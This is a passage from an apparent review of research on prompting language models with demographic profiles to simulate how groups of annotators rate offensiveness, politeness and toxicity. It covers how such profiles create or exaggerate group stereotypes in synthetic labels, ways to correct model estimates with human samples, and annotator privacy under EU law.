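Occhipinti and colleagues tested how closely such answers match those of real groups. They ran 23 open-weight models, which anyone can download, with 4 to 70 billion parameters on three tasks from the DEMO collection: the intimacy of tweets, the offensiveness of Reddit comments and the politeness of emails. Eleven of the models came both as a base model, trained only to continue text, and as an instruction-tuned model, trained further to follow instructions.

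Each prompt contained a question, a text and five possible answers, from A to E. Some prompts began with a profile, such as "You are 35 to 39 years old." Occhipinti and colleagues recorded the probability the model gave to each letter, rather than asking it to pick an answer, and treated the five probabilities as its prediction of how the group's ratings would be spread. They scored the prediction with the similarity measure based on earth mover's distance, where 1 is a perfect match.

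In one of their examples, four men and four women rated the comment about politicians who legislate about women's bodies. The table shows the predictions of a 70-billion-parameter Llama model.

| Profile | A (not offensive) | B | C | D | E (very offensive) | Match with the men | Match with the women |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.00 | 0.07 | 0.40 | 0.52 | 0.01 | 0.76 | 0.64 |
| Man | 0.12 | 0.46 | 0.28 | 0.13 | 0.01 | 0.91 | 0.80 |
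| Woman | 0.84 | 0.13 | 0.02 | 0.01 | 0.00 | 0.67 | 0.67 |

Each profile improved the match between the model's predictions and the ratings of the group it named. But the "man" profile predicted the women's ratings better than the "woman" profile did. With the "woman" profile, the model put nearly all its probability on "not offensive at all", although only two of the four women chose that answer. A profile can therefore improve the match with a group without capturing what is particular to that group.

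### The default perspective

A model without a profile still matches some groups better than others. The predictions matched White annotators' ratings better than Black annotators' ratings, by 0.089 on average for base models and 0.047 for instruction-tuned ones. On a five-point scale, 0.047 is equivalent to moving about a fifth of the probability one step further from the group's ratings.

Part of this gap arises because many texts had only one Black rater, and a single rating is harder to match than the spread of several. Occhipinti and colleagues therefore repeated the comparison with one randomly chosen rating per group for each text. The gap shrank sharply for base models and reversed for a few, but every instruction-tuned model still matched white annotators better.

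In *Sociodemographic Prompting is Not Yet an Effective Approach for Simulating Subjective Judgments*, Sun, Choi and colleagues (2023) had found the same racial pattern in nine older models. They compared the models' predictions with each group's average offensiveness and politeness ratings in POPQUORN. The averages for Black and Asian annotators come from fewer people, so the later result, which used equal numbers of ratings, is better evidence.

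The other defaults are less consistent. Every model was closest to college-educated annotators when the three tasks were combined, but on offensiveness alone, 9 of the 12 instruction-tuned models were closest to people with a high school education or less. Models matched men and women about equally well. Base models were generally closest to the oldest annotators, while most instruction-tuned models were closest to the youngest.

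*The Ghost Annotator* (2026) compares models with annotators from different world regions. When it profiled the models on three other content moderation datasets, they were consistently least similar to men aged 18 to 30 from Sub-Saharan Africa and most similar to women aged 30 to 50 from Oceania. But the pattern varied from model to model in the more direct comparison, where the models' and annotators' labels came from the same dataset.

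### What a profile changes

Adding a profile improved the average match for 10 of the 11 base models, and base models as a whole improved for every group. It helped five of the 12 instruction-tuned models, made no difference to two and hurt five. The average change across all 12 was close to zero, which could suggest that profiles are harmless.

The results for separate groups are less reassuring. On offensiveness, telling an instruction-tuned model to answer as a Black person lowered its match with Black annotators by 0.074. The drop was 0.035 for both Asian annotators and women. The largest drop in the study was 0.087, for Black women, which is equivalent to moving about 35% of the model's probability one step further from their real ratings on the rating scale.

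The overall average hides these losses, partly because White annotators and men gained slightly. It also covers 16 single-attribute groups, so a loss of 0.074 for one group lowers it by less than 0.005. Half of those groups are age brackets, for which profiles made no clear difference. Combining tasks shrinks the losses further. The loss for Black annotators across all three tasks was 0.033, because it was only 0.018 on intimacy and no minority profile did harm on politeness. A developer who checks only the overall average could conclude that profiles have no effect, and then use them to stand in for Black women on the task where they do the most harm.

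### Wrong about the group, or wrong about the text?

Occhipinti and colleagues conclude that a profile moves an instruction-tuned model towards a stereotype of the group. Their figures only partly support this, because a model can also be wrong about how offensive people in general find a comment.

On a scale from 0 to 1, Black annotators rated comments 0.052 more offensive than the average annotator did. Giving the instruction-tuned models a Black profile raised their ratings by 0.080, about 50% more than that difference. The change was in the right direction, but the match with Black annotators' ratings fell by 0.074, almost as much as the ratings rose. The models must therefore have already been rating most comments at least as offensive as Black annotators did without a profile. If so, even an accurate increase of 0.052 would have made the match worse. Roughly two thirds of the loss may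 come from this starting error and a third from exaggerating the group difference.

Comparing two profiles with each other removes any shift that both have in common. The table does this with the published averages.

| Difference in average rating | Real annotators | Base models | Instruction-tuned models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Offensiveness, Black minus white | +0.070 | +0.075 | +0.106 |
| Offensiveness, women minus men | −0.003 | +0.018 | +0.043 |
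| Politeness, Black minus white | +0.029 | −0.032 | −0.048 |
| Politeness, Asian minus white | −0.026 | −0.007 | −0.022 |

Base models reproduced the racial difference in offensiveness ratings almost exactly, while instruction-tuned models exaggerated it. Both kinds of model produced a gender difference that hardly exists among the annotators, and instruction-tuned models produced a larger one. This gender difference is the clearest sign of a stereotype in the data. On politeness, both kinds of model got the direction wrong for Black annotators. In instruction-tuned models, the Asian profile lowered politeness ratings by about the right amount compared with the white profile. Occhipinti and colleagues also count the Asian profile as moving politeness ratings the wrong way because it raised them, but nearly every profile did.

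The general shift also explains much of the apparent success of profiles. Models without a profile rated the emails 0.38 on average, far below the human average of 0.58, so almost any profile that raised the ratings improved the match. Only 5 of the 11 race and gender profiles moved politeness ratings in the direction the group actually differed. Base models initially overrated offensiveness, and most profiles lowered their ratings, so the improved match for every group doesn't show that the models had captured each group's perspective.

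*Persona Prompting as a Lens on LLM Social Reasoning* (Yang, Hechtbauer and colleagues, 2026) found a similar effect with hate speech. Three models labelled 500 posts as normal, offensive or hate speech under 21 single-attribute personas. All three tended to label posts too severely. Mistral's error fell from 0.72 to 0.55 when the persona was an atheist, and by the same amount when the persona was not lonely. Not being lonely is unlikely to give someone special insight into hate speech, so a more plausible explanation is that both personas made the model less severe, which counteracted its tendency to label posts too severely.

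### Changing the model or the wording

The effect of a persona also depended on the model. Of Yang and colleagues' 21 personas, 11 significantly improved Mistral's labels, while 16 significantly worsened those of a Qwen model. The hate speech data had no information about annotators, so Yang and colleagues couldn't test whether a persona matched its real group. In a second experiment, they compared personas with real annotators of the same age group and ethnicity on film reviews and commonsense questions. No persona significantly improved the match, and the personas nearly always agreed with one another. Real people also agree about most film reviews, so there may have been little disagreement for the personas to reproduce.

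Sun and colleagues asked language models questions such as "How offensive does a White person think the following text is?" Naming the race improved GPT-3.5's predictions of how offensive Black annotators would find a text, but made no difference to GPT-4's. It made both models worse at predicting Black annotators' politeness ratings. Some models refused to answer fairly often, especially when a prompt about offensiveness mentioned Black people.

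*Sensitivity, Performance, Robustness* (Beck, Schuff and colleagues, 2023), the largest of the early comparisons, tested 17 instruction-tuned models on seven datasets covering toxicity, hate speech, stance and sentiment. Adding profiles changed more than 80% of one model's labels on some datasets. No text's label changed in every model, so the changes depended heavily on the model as well as on the text and the profile.

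Beck and colleagues found some gains in accuracy when they gave the models each annotator's real profile. One model's accuracy at predicting individual toxicity ratings rose from 42% to 45%, and another's from 43% to 44%. On sentiment, the gains were 4 and 3 percentage points.

Beck and colleagues also reported gains of up to 8 points in predicting the majority label, but these are weaker evidence for perspective-taking. Five of the seven datasets had no annotator profiles, so they borrowed profiles from the toxicity dataset. One model's accuracy on the news comments in Goyal and colleagues' dataset rose from 58% to 64%, even though the profiles did not describe the people who had labelled those comments. Each text received five profiles, and the final label was the majority of the five answers. Taking a vote among five slightly different prompts may improve accuracy regardless of whom the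 profiles describe.

Rewording the instruction without changing its meaning altered up to 35% of the labels on one dataset. The same rewording changed 24% when the prompt had no profile, so most of this instability is unrelated to demographics. If adding a profile changes a fifth of a model's answers and a paraphrase changes a quarter, a researcher needs to test several wordings to tell whether the profile itself had any effect.

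Occhipinti and colleagues tried a second wording, in which the profile appears as an interview answer ("I am White") instead of a statement about "you". Results for base models hardly changed. In instruction-tuned models, the profile lowered the match for all 16 groups under this wording, including white annotators and men. The profile therefore lowered the match for Black annotators under both wordings, but raised it for majority groups only under the first.

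The effect of demographic prompting also depends on the task. *Demographic Prompting at Scale* (2026) found that prompts with one to three attributes improved the match with human toxicity ratings in four of five models. The prompts helped little with politeness and offensiveness ratings, and for two of the models, no demographic prompt improved sentiment labels. Hu and Collier found that facts about annotators explained more of the variance in toxicity labels than in the labels for any other labelling task they studied.

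### Asking for a percentage

Amin, Tian and colleagues (2026) make the opposing case in *From Fallback to Frontline*. They ask a model what percentage of a group would rate a comment as toxic, instead of telling it to play a member of that group, and compare its estimate with the real percentage. They argue that people asked about a group are also only estimating, so the useful question is whether models or people estimate better.

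Their main test used 120 online comments. About 55 women, 54 men and 15 non-binary people rated each comment for themselves, and the share of each group that called it toxic served as the correct answer. Other people and a range of language models then estimated those shares without seeing the ratings.

Amin and colleagues split the expected squared error of an average of k estimates into three parts:

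expected squared error = b² + γV + (1 − γ)V / k

Here b is the bias, the amount by which the estimates are too high or too low on average. V is the variance of a single estimate around the average estimate, and γ is the correlation between the errors of two estimates. Asking more people reduces only the last part. If everyone shares a misconception, it remains in the bias, and if their errors are correlated, some of the variance remains too.

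Suppose 60% of a group objects to a comment, and each member's answer is recorded as 1 if they object and 0 if they don't. A randomly chosen member's answer is an unbiased estimate of the group's share, with a variance of 0.6 × 0.4 = 0.24. Averaging the answers of n independently chosen members divides the variance by n. If a model always answers 85%, its estimate has no variance but a bias of 0.25, which gives a squared error of 0.0625.

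| Source of the estimate | Expected squared error |
|---|---|
| One member | 0.24 |
| Two members | 0.12 |
| Four members | 0.06 |
| Ten members | 0.024 |
| Model that always answers 85% | 0.0625 |

A model that is wrong by 25 percentage points is thus about as good as four members of the group, partly because four people give only a rough estimate of the group's view. Asking the model ten times wouldn't reduce its error, because it would give the same wrong answer each time. The model's advantage also depends on how much the group disagrees. If 95% of members object, one member's answer has a variance of only 0.0475, so a single member is better than a model with the same bias.

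In the experiment, one estimate from a model was about as accurate as the average of three to five women's own ratings. For all three gender groups, three GPT models also estimated the share of members who would object more accurately than individual people did. People tended to underestimate this share, and women estimating men's judgments did especially badly.

Amin and colleagues explain the human errors by dividing bias again, into two kinds. An older person who estimates how young people read the slang word "slay" may think of the wrong young people, and may also see a threat where young people see a compliment. If each mistake shifts the estimate by 0.1 in the same direction, the squared error is 0.04, twice the 0.02 that the two would add separately. If the mistakes shift it in opposite directions, they cancel. Amin and colleagues suggest that a model's errors come from separate stages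 of training and are less likely to reinforce each other. This is plausible, but nobody can observe the two kinds of bias directly, and Amin and colleagues call their evidence for the idea soft.

The published bias figures can also be misleading. They average signed errors over all comments, so a model that is 30 points too high on half of the comments and 30 points too low on the rest would appear unbiased. The comparison with three to five women relies on squared error, which doesn't have this problem.

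### Specific groups and step-by-step reasoning

In the same experiments, all 16 models tested had larger errors on the DICES chatbot safety ratings for college-educated women than for college-educated people in general, and still larger errors for college-educated Black and Latina women. Errors were also generally larger for racial groups that make up a smaller share of the population.

Amin and colleagues attribute this increase to sparse or stereotyped training data. But part of it could come from the measurement, because the "correct" share for a small group is estimated from few people. If only ten members rated a conversation and 60% of such people would object, chance alone adds 0.024 to the squared error on average. A more specific group is also not always harder to predict. In several models, errors fell from young people to young men to young men with no more than a high school education.

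A model can have a low error without distinguishing between groups if it makes a good guess about people in general and gives that answer for every group. To check for this, Amin and colleagues calculated the difference between two groups' real shares on each comment. They then correlated those differences with the differences between the estimated shares. A model that ignored the group would score zero.

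For women and men, the best model scored 0.34, compared with 0.27 for people estimating their own group's judgments, a difference that could easily be due to chance. For men and non-binary people, human estimators scored 0.31 and several models scored below 0.08. A model can therefore be good at estimating how many people will object to a comment and still be poor at identifying which comments men and non-binary people judge differently. The human scores are also low, so asking a few members to estimate their group's judgments is not a reliable substitute for asking more members for their own views.

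Reasoning step by step before answering sometimes made the estimates less accurate. For a comment that included the phrase "men are trash", a Qwen model reasoned that non-binary people were not the target and estimated that 42% of them would call it toxic, but 89% did. Amin and colleagues call this criterion drift, where the model stops estimating what people would say and starts applying a definition of toxicity. In the reasoning they inspected, this lowered the estimates. It therefore improved the accuracy of a smaller Qwen model, whose estimates averaged 79% when the real average was 63%, and reduced the accuracy of models whose estimates were already too low.

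Wang and colleagues report a benefit from reasoning, but they used a fixed format in which the model first estimates how people in general would react, then considers whether the annotator's background would change that. In nine models prompted without further training, this raised the F1 score on individual labels from 0.414 to 0.426. It predicted a group's share no better than supplying the attributes alone did (a squared error of 0.235 against 0.230). A structured format may prevent some criterion drift, though its gains so far are small.

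### Why the two studies disagree

Occhipinti and colleagues compare a model given a profile to the same model without one, while Amin and colleagues compare a model to a handful of people. Both results can be true, since a model could match four annotators and still do worse when told whose view to give. The main experiments in *From Fallback to Frontline* always name a group, so they don't show how much naming it affects the results.

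Amin and colleagues suggest that other studies got poor results partly because they tried to predict the full distribution of opinions, which is harder than predicting an average. That is a fair point for ratings on a five-point scale. But when the question is whether a comment is toxic or not, the share of people who say yes gives both the average and the full distribution, so the choice of target can't be the whole explanation.

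How the researchers obtained the prediction probably matters more. An instruction-tuned model that has to pick a letter usually puts most of its probability on one or two options. That probability reflects the model's confidence in its answer and may have little to do with how many people would agree. A model could put 95% of its probability on D when asked what the typical Black reader would choose, yet estimate, if asked, that only 40% of Black readers would choose it. Amin and colleagues cite earlier work in which models described the spread of opinion more accurately than they simulated it through role-play. Asking for a group's view in the third person isn't enough by itself, since Sun and colleagues did so with poor results, although their models were older and had to give one whole number even when the group's average fell between two.

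The disagreement also looks larger than it is because the strongest results for models concern women and men, while the worst results for profiles concern Black annotators. Where Amin and colleagues examined race, their models also tended to be less accurate for Black raters than for white raters.

Both studies also suggest that training a model to follow instructions has a drawback. Amin and colleagues compared base models with versions trained this way. In a Gemma model with 12 billion parameters, the training raised the average bias from 0.009 to 0.098 and lowered the variance from 0.033 to 0.001. The trained versions were still more accurate when asked once, because the drop in variance outweighed the added bias. Larger models don't seem to solve the problem either. In Occhipinti and colleagues' study, larger models matched annotators better overall, but the benefit of adding a profile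 had no correlation with model size (0.016).

A more decisive test would give the same models the same texts, asking them in one prompt to answer as a Black woman and in another to estimate what share of Black women would choose each rating. A third prompt should name no group.

### Newer models

Amin and colleagues included GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.4, but most of these studies used smaller or older models. *Multi-Perspective LLM Annotations for Valid Analyses in Subjective Tasks* (Mehrotra, Visokay and Gligorić, 2026) tested eight models, including GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, on politeness and offensiveness ratings from POPQUORN. The goal was to estimate each age group's average rating over a whole collection of texts, and the main results are for GPT-5.2.

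On politeness, GPT-5.2 did reasonably well without a profile, with an average error of 7.5 percentage points. On offensiveness, the error was above 19 points with or without a profile, and 14 points when the prompt included a few labelled examples. The error was largest for people aged 50 or over, at 28 points with a profile. For people aged 35 to 49, the confidence interval calculated from the profile-based ratings missed the true average in all 20 trials.

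*Large language models underrepresent malice and overreport virtue* (2026) gave survey personas to four Claude models from October 2026, including Opus 5.5 and Fable 5.1. But the personas answered questions about motives in a described scenario, so the results are at most indirect evidence about how well the newest models predict a group's ratings of offensive text.

Mehrotra and colleagues got much better results by combining the model's ratings with those of a small sample of people. Suppose the model's ratings for people aged 50 or over average 2.6 across all the texts, but are 0.7 points too high on the few texts that people of that age have also rated. Subtracting 0.7 gives a corrected average of 1.9. A correction of this kind, using a random sample that included about 22 ratings from people aged 50 or over, cut the average error on offensiveness to 3.9 points.

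This is compatible with the finding that one model estimate is worth three to five people, because the two results concern different tasks. To estimate a group's views on each of 1,000 comments, a builder would need thousands of human ratings to do better than a model worth four people per comment. A few dozen ratings can be enough to estimate the group's average over all 1,000, because differences between raters largely cancel out. If a model consistently overrates offensiveness, averaging over more comments doesn't reduce that error.

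## How can demographic conditioning put stereotypes into a dataset, and what limits this?

A language model's wrong guess about how a group would rate a comment does little harm as long as everyone treats it as a guess. It can do more harm once a dataset builder stores it as a label, because later users may assume that members of the group provided that rating. Each step that leads a builder to do this can seem reasonable.

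### Filling the gaps

The dataset builder first needs demographic categories, which tend to be coarse when there are few annotators. Occhipinti and colleagues had to drop non-binary people, Hispanic and Latino people, and people with less than a high school education because too few took part. Yet Pei and Jurgens had found one of their larger gaps between Hispanic and white annotators, so a "Hispanic" profile could easily be wrong, and nobody checked whether it was.

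Dividing the labels by group leaves very few in each. The offensiveness data that Occhipinti and colleagues kept had about eight ratings per comment. On many comments, only one rating came from a Black annotator or only one from an Asian annotator, so a soft label for that group would be one person's answer.

Language models can fill in missing labels cheaply. Xu and colleagues, who built DEM-MoE, told language models to rate texts as a particular annotator and explain each rating from that person's demographic perspective. The only example in their offensiveness prompt gives the top rating to a comment that "directly targets individuals of my demographic". Such a prompt encourages the model to give a demographic reason for its rating, whether or not members of the group would have one.

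If the builder adds generated labels without marking them, they look like human labels, each with a comment, a rating and a set of attributes. A model trained on the dataset learns from both in the same way.

### A gender gap that the annotators don't have

Occhipinti and colleagues found that, on a scale from 0 to 1, women rated comments 0.003 less offensive than men did, which is practically no difference. In their tests of instruction-tuned models, the "woman" profile raised offensiveness ratings by 0.039 on average and the "man" profile lowered them by 0.004. Labels drawn from these models would therefore show women rating comments 0.043 more offensive than men do, or about 0.17 points on a five-point scale.

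The same gap appears within each racial group:

| Annotators | Women minus men, real ratings | Women minus men, shift from profiles |
|---|---|---|
| All | −0.003 | +0.043 |
| Black | 0.000 | +0.041 |
| White | −0.011 | +0.030 |
| Asian | −0.026 | +0.042 |

The real figures for Black and Asian annotators come from few people, so the differences between rows may be due to chance. But the models add a similar amount each time, which suggests a general assumption that women take more offence. The amounts added are averages over a dozen models, and any one model could add more or less.

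Mixing generated labels with human ones reduces the gap but does not remove it. The gap in the dataset is 0.020 when half of the labels are generated and 0.034 when four fifths are.

Generating more labels also makes the gap look more certain. Suppose individual ratings have a standard deviation of 0.25. With 100 labels per gender, the standard error of the difference is 0.035, so a gap of 0.043 could easily be chance. With 10,000 per gender, the standard error is 0.0035, and the same gap is 12 standard errors from zero. A significance test would correctly show that the two sets of labels differ, but the difference would come from the language model.

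A small human sample can also mislead. In a sample of 1,000 offensiveness ratings that Mehrotra and colleagues took from POPQUORN, men gave significantly higher ratings than women (1.77 against 1.58 out of 5), but Pei and Jurgens found no significant gender difference in the full data. Recruiting more people tends to correct this kind of error, while generating more labels with a model only repeats the model's bias.

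A classifier such as Jury Learning, trained on the generated labels, would learn to predict stricter labels from women. A moderator who added women to a jury would then get harsher verdicts, although the real women in the data were no stricter than the men. If the test data also contained generated labels, learning this false gap would improve the classifier's score.

### Why language models misportray and flatten groups

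In *Large language models that replace human participants can harmfully misportray and flatten identity groups*, Wang, Morgenstern and Dickerson (2024) trace such errors to how language models learn. Text on the web rarely records its author's identity, and when a text mentions an identity, as in "the Asian person", an outsider may well have written it. A model told to answer as a member of a group may therefore imitate what outsiders write about that group, which the paper calls misportrayal. The paper attributes flattening, a loss of variety within a group, to training that rewards the most likely continuation of a text.

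Wang and colleagues tested both ideas with 3,200 people in the United States and 16 identities defined by race, gender, age, disability, or race and gender together. Some participants answered questions as themselves, and others answered as they imagined a member of another group would. Four language models were told to answer the same questions from the perspective of a given identity. The researchers then used six measures to check whether the models' answers were closer to those of real members or to the outsiders' imitations.

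When the models were asked what life in America is like for the group, their answers as non-binary people were significantly closer to the imitations in 16 of 24 comparisons (six measures for each of four models). The count was 18 for people with impaired vision and 23 for white people. The count for white people may be so high because they seldom mention their own race, which leaves much of the text about whiteness to others. The six measures overlap, so these counts are less conclusive than 24 separate tests would be. In one answer about immigration, GPT-4, writing as a person with impaired vision, mentioned not being able to fully see images of crowds at the border.

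However, the researchers found no misportrayal on labelling tasks. They asked people of different races whether three posts were toxic, including the post about government benefits that Sap and colleagues had used. Identity made little difference to people's or models' answers. The researchers conclude that generated labels may be acceptable for some datasets that would cost too much to label by hand.

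This result doesn't conflict with the false gender gap, because the toxicity questions compared races, not genders. Also, with about 100 answers per group, a gap of 0.043 would be only slightly larger than its standard error, while Occhipinti and colleagues had 1,500 comments.

The evidence for flattening is broader. On every question, all four models gave less varied answers than people did, by nearly every measure. In 100 answers to a question, GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 typically covered only three of the five points on the rating scale. Raising the temperature, a setting that makes a model's output more random, did not solve this. GPT-4 began to produce nonsense before its answers became as varied in meaning as people's.

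Flattened labels make a group look more united than it is. If 60% of a group would object to a comment but the model answers "offensive" 95 times out of 100, the soft label is 0.95, and the 40% who wouldn't object are represented as only 5%.

Wang and colleagues' explanation that losses such as cross-entropy cause flattening is less convincing, because cross-entropy rewards a model for matching the real spread of answers. Instruction tuning is a more likely cause. On a measure of spread where 1 means equal probability for all five ratings, Occhipinti and colleagues' base models averaged 0.92 and their instruction-tuned models 0.27. Wang and colleagues tested no base models, so they couldn't separate the two explanations. Base models aren't necessarily a solution, since their almost even spread may not match the group's real spread.

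Their four models date from 2023 and have long been superseded. Lutz, Sen and colleagues (2025), in *The Prompt Makes the Person(a)*, still found systematic differences between demographic groups when five language models wrote self-descriptions. The descriptions differed in variety and in the number of words that set a group apart from others.

Some builders use profiles only to get a wider range of answers. Wang and colleagues found that sensitive attributes were unnecessary for this. Profiles based on personality types, star signs, or invented characters with hobbies and pets produced at least as much variety.

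### Where synthetic labels helped DEM-MoE

Xu and colleagues tested whether generated labels could improve a model of real annotators. They first compared four language models' ratings with those of real people. The table shows the average error of the most accurate model overall, a 70-billion-parameter Llama model, and the results of training DEM-MoE on a mixture of real and generated labels.

| Task | Agreement among people (1 is perfect) | Llama's error | Error from always guessing the average | Effect of generated labels on DEM-MoE |
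|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chatbot safety | 0.24 | 0.49 | 0.83 | Helped |
| Offensiveness | 0.29 | 0.78 | 0.82 | Helped |
| Politeness | 0.44 | 0.93 | 0.85 | Little or no benefit |
| Doctors' communication | 0.29 | 1.02 | 0.87 | No benefit |

Across all four tasks, generated labels helped only where Llama was more accurate than guessing the average. This is a simpler explanation than Xu and colleagues' suggestion that generated labels help where people disagree most, and it fits the results better. People disagreed as much about doctors' communication as about offensiveness, but the labels helped only with offensiveness. A builder could compare the model's accuracy with that of guessing the average on a small set of human ratings before generating any labels.

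The improvements may have little to do with groups. Xu and colleagues tried adding labels from randomly chosen profiles and from profiles they selected to cover a range of views. The random profiles helped more on offensiveness and safety, so the extra labels may mainly have taught DEM-MoE more about the texts.

A model can also have a lower average error and still contain a stereotype. A false gender gap of 0.17 points shifts each gender's predictions by less than a tenth of a point. If the typical error on one rating is 1 point, this shift raises it to only about 1.004. Better predictions of the texts could easily outweigh that increase, so a builder has to compare the groups' average ratings directly.

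One of the training methods could make stereotypes worse. It gives a generated label more weight when the model's estimated accuracy is higher and when the profile is rarer. Other things being equal, a label for a cluster of profiles that makes up 2% of the data counts 25 times as much as one for a cluster that makes up half. Rare groups also have the fewest human ratings for estimating accuracy, so the labels that are hardest to check can have the most influence. Xu and colleagues checked accuracy by group and generally found no disadvantage for small groups, though the exceptions included people with less than a high school diploma on politeness ratings.

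### Which harms have researchers measured?

Studies have found that demographic profiles can create a gender difference that annotators don't have, exaggerate a racial difference that they do have, and make a group's answers too uniform. There is less direct evidence that a model trained on the generated labels learns these distortions. Occhipinti and colleagues did not train a model on such labels. Xu and colleagues did, but they reported the model's errors rather than the differences between groups that it had learned. A model will probably learn a consistent difference between groups from its training labels, but how much of that difference remains when most of the labels come from people is an open question.

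Claims of other harms rely on argument. Xu and Jurgens warn that treating demographics as separate variables can reinforce the boundaries between groups and hide the institutions and relationships behind them. This could happen if a dataset led people to believe that women are more easily offended, but Xu and Jurgens cite no measurement of such a change in belief.

Wang, Morgenstern and Dickerson cite historical examples of studies in which sighted people wore blindfolds to simulate blindness, and of caretakers of autistic people who pressed for medical treatment when autistic people preferred accommodation and less stigma. These cases show that speaking for a group can cause harm. They are weaker evidence about generated labels, because the effect of those labels depends on how a builder uses them. A pilot study that later recruits real participants carries much less risk than a dataset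 that presents generated labels as a community's opinion.

### Correcting model labels with human labels

In its simplest form, the correction that Mehrotra and colleagues published in March 2026 estimates a group's average as:

estimate = (1/n) Σᵢ [ mᵢ + ξᵢ (hᵢ − mᵢ) / πᵢ ]

Here mᵢ is the model's rating, hᵢ is a human's rating, ξᵢ is 1 if the builder collected the human rating and 0 if not, and πᵢ is the chance of collecting it. If that chance was one in five, each correction counts five times, because it also stands in for four ratings that nobody checked. On average, the corrections cancel the model's errors, however biased the model is.

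The results below are for GPT-5.2 on offensiveness, with 200 human ratings in each of 20 trials. Errors are in percentage points.

| Method | Confidence intervals that contained the real average | Average error across age groups | Error for people aged 50 or over |
|---|---|---|---|
| Profile only | 13% | 19.7 | 28.4 |
| Corrected with a random sample | 95% | 3.9 | 5.6 |
| Corrected with a targeted sample | 95% | 6.0 | 5.2 |

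Targeted sampling, the new part of the method, predicts which annotators the model will be least accurate for and collects more ratings from them. In this case, it collected about 26 ratings from people aged 50 or over instead of 22. That lowered the group's error by 0.4 points but raised the error for people under 35 from 2.4 to 7.3. On politeness, the oldest group's error fell more, from 13.6 to 11.2, but a random sample was again better overall. Random sampling looks like the better default for most projects.

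Targeting doesn't always collect more ratings from minorities either. On offensiveness, it collected about seven ratings from Black annotators, compared with nine under random sampling. The method targets large errors, which can also come from disagreement within a group. Mehrotra and colleagues report accuracy only by age. Seven ratings would give a very rough correction for any group.

Small samples also limit how well the method can correct the false gender gap. Suppose a builder checks 50 ratings from women and 50 from men, and the difference between a human's rating and the model's has a standard deviation of 0.25. The corrected gap then has a standard error of 0.05, which is larger than the false gap of 0.043. The builder would need about 600 ratings from each gender to distinguish a gap of that size from zero with confidence. The smaller sample would still give a valid confidence interval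 of about ±0.10, wide enough to show that the gap is not an established fact.

The method corrects a group's average over a collection of texts, but not the individual labels. Even if a dataset builder subtracted the average error from every generated label, the labels might still be too high on some comments and too low on others. The method is therefore a weak safeguard for training data, though it works well for studies of group averages.

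### Shuffling, marking and recruiting

A dataset builder can adapt the control that Orlikowski and colleagues used in 2023. After generating labels, the builder shuffles the profiles across the labels, trains one model with the real profiles and another with the shuffled ones, and tests both on human labels. If the model trained with shuffled profiles does as well, the profiles have added nothing useful.

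Comparing the profiles with shuffled ones would catch some stereotypes and miss others. For gender, the profiles produce a gap of 0.043 where the real gap is −0.003. Shuffled profiles would produce a gap of about zero, which is much closer. For race, Black annotators rated comments 0.070 higher than white annotators did, and the profiles produce a difference of 0.106. The profiles exaggerate the difference by half, but the comparison would miss this because their error of 0.036 is smaller than the 0.070 error that shuffled profiles would give.

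Marking generated labels takes less work. Xu and colleagues recommend labelling synthetic data clearly, using it sparingly and never letting it replace real judgments. A useful mark would record the model, prompt and profile behind each label, so that later users could remove or regenerate it. The mark has to stay with the individual label, because nobody can separate human and generated labels once a builder combines them into one gold or soft label.

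Recruiting people from the group avoids the problem more directly, and both Occhipinti and colleagues and Mehrotra and colleagues say that profiles should not replace it. The cost can be modest. For the data on doctors' communication, Xu and colleagues paid annotators $15.87 an hour, and rating 15 excerpts took about 25 minutes, so each rating cost roughly 44 cents. Ten more raters for each of 100 excerpts would cost about $440 before the recruitment platform's fees. Generating a million labels would still be far cheaper than collecting them from people, but researchers who need to know what one group thinks about a few hundred texts can often afford to recruit its members.

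A dataset builder also has to recruit the right group. Xu and colleagues' annotators imagined being men with prostate cancer, but the study aimed for half of them to be women. Their ratings may resemble the outsiders' imitations in Wang, Morgenstern and Dickerson's study more than the views of actual patients. Recruitment can also unfairly burden small groups. Mehrotra and colleagues point out that models often do worst on marginalized groups, so targeted sampling gives those people more of the work, and they argue that pay should reflect this.

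### Annotators' privacy

All these safeguards require knowing who the annotators are, and a few attributes together can identify a person. In the data on doctors' communication, 589 annotators had 478 different combinations of eight attributes, including race, age and trust in doctors. At most 111 of those combinations could have been shared, so at least 367 annotators had a unique one. Anyone who recognized a profile could read that person's answers, and an annotator model could also predict judgments the person never gave.

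Removing account names only partly protects annotators' privacy. *A View From Somewhere* (2023), a dataset of judgments about which faces look alike, replaces account names with random codes but publishes each annotator's age, nationality, ancestry and gender identity, with their consent. Someone who knows an annotator might still recognize them from an unusual combination of attributes. How much this matters depends on the task. An opinion about two similar faces is harmless, but someone could lose a job over a record of finding racist posts inoffensive.

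Collecting less information about annotators is safer. Fleisig and colleagues suggest asking about online habits instead of traits such as sexual orientation, whose disclosure can expose people to discrimination. However, a long enough survey also identifies people. Orlikowski and colleagues used only self-reported attributes, and point out that further information about annotators is sometimes irrelevant to the task. Demographics add little to a person's own past labels, so a builder who has those labels often has no good reason to ask about demographics.

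The European Union's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) treats racial or ethnic origin, political opinions, health and sexual orientation as special categories of data, which organizations may not process unless an exception applies, such as the person's explicit consent. Age and education are ordinary personal data with looser rules. Crowd workers who need the job may not consent freely, so letting them skip demographic questions without losing pay is a sensible minimum.

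A recent change to the EU's AI Act adds another legal basis. The amending regulation was published on 24 July 2026 and took effect three days later (Cuatrecasas, *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published*, 2026). According to the law firm DLA Piper, the Act's new Article 4a allows the use of special-category data to detect and correct bias. Providers of high-risk AI systems may do this only when strictly necessary, and only if other data, including synthetic or anonymized data, would not achieve the aim. A provider could cite errors in generated labels as evidence that synthetic data is not good enough. But the article concerns bias, so a project that uses annotators' race or politics only to predict their labels more accurately would probably still need consent or another exception.

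The GDPR may also change. In July, Addleshaw Goddard (2026) noted that a separate proposal to amend it still had to go through the legislative process. *Mehr KI-Training, weniger Datenschutz* (Rudl, 2026) reports that in October member states agreed on a position, not yet law, that would open more personal data to AI training.

Annotators could lose some protection as workers. Turki (2026), in *Workplace Data Abuses Could Soon Be Harder to Uncover*, reports on a European Trade Union Institute study that concludes the proposal weakens data protection rights for all workers in the EU. Uber drivers have used the GDPR's right of access to defend their rights at work, and annotators in the EU can use it to ask what a company has recorded about their race, politics and the labels they gave.

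## Whose judgment should count when a system must give one answer?

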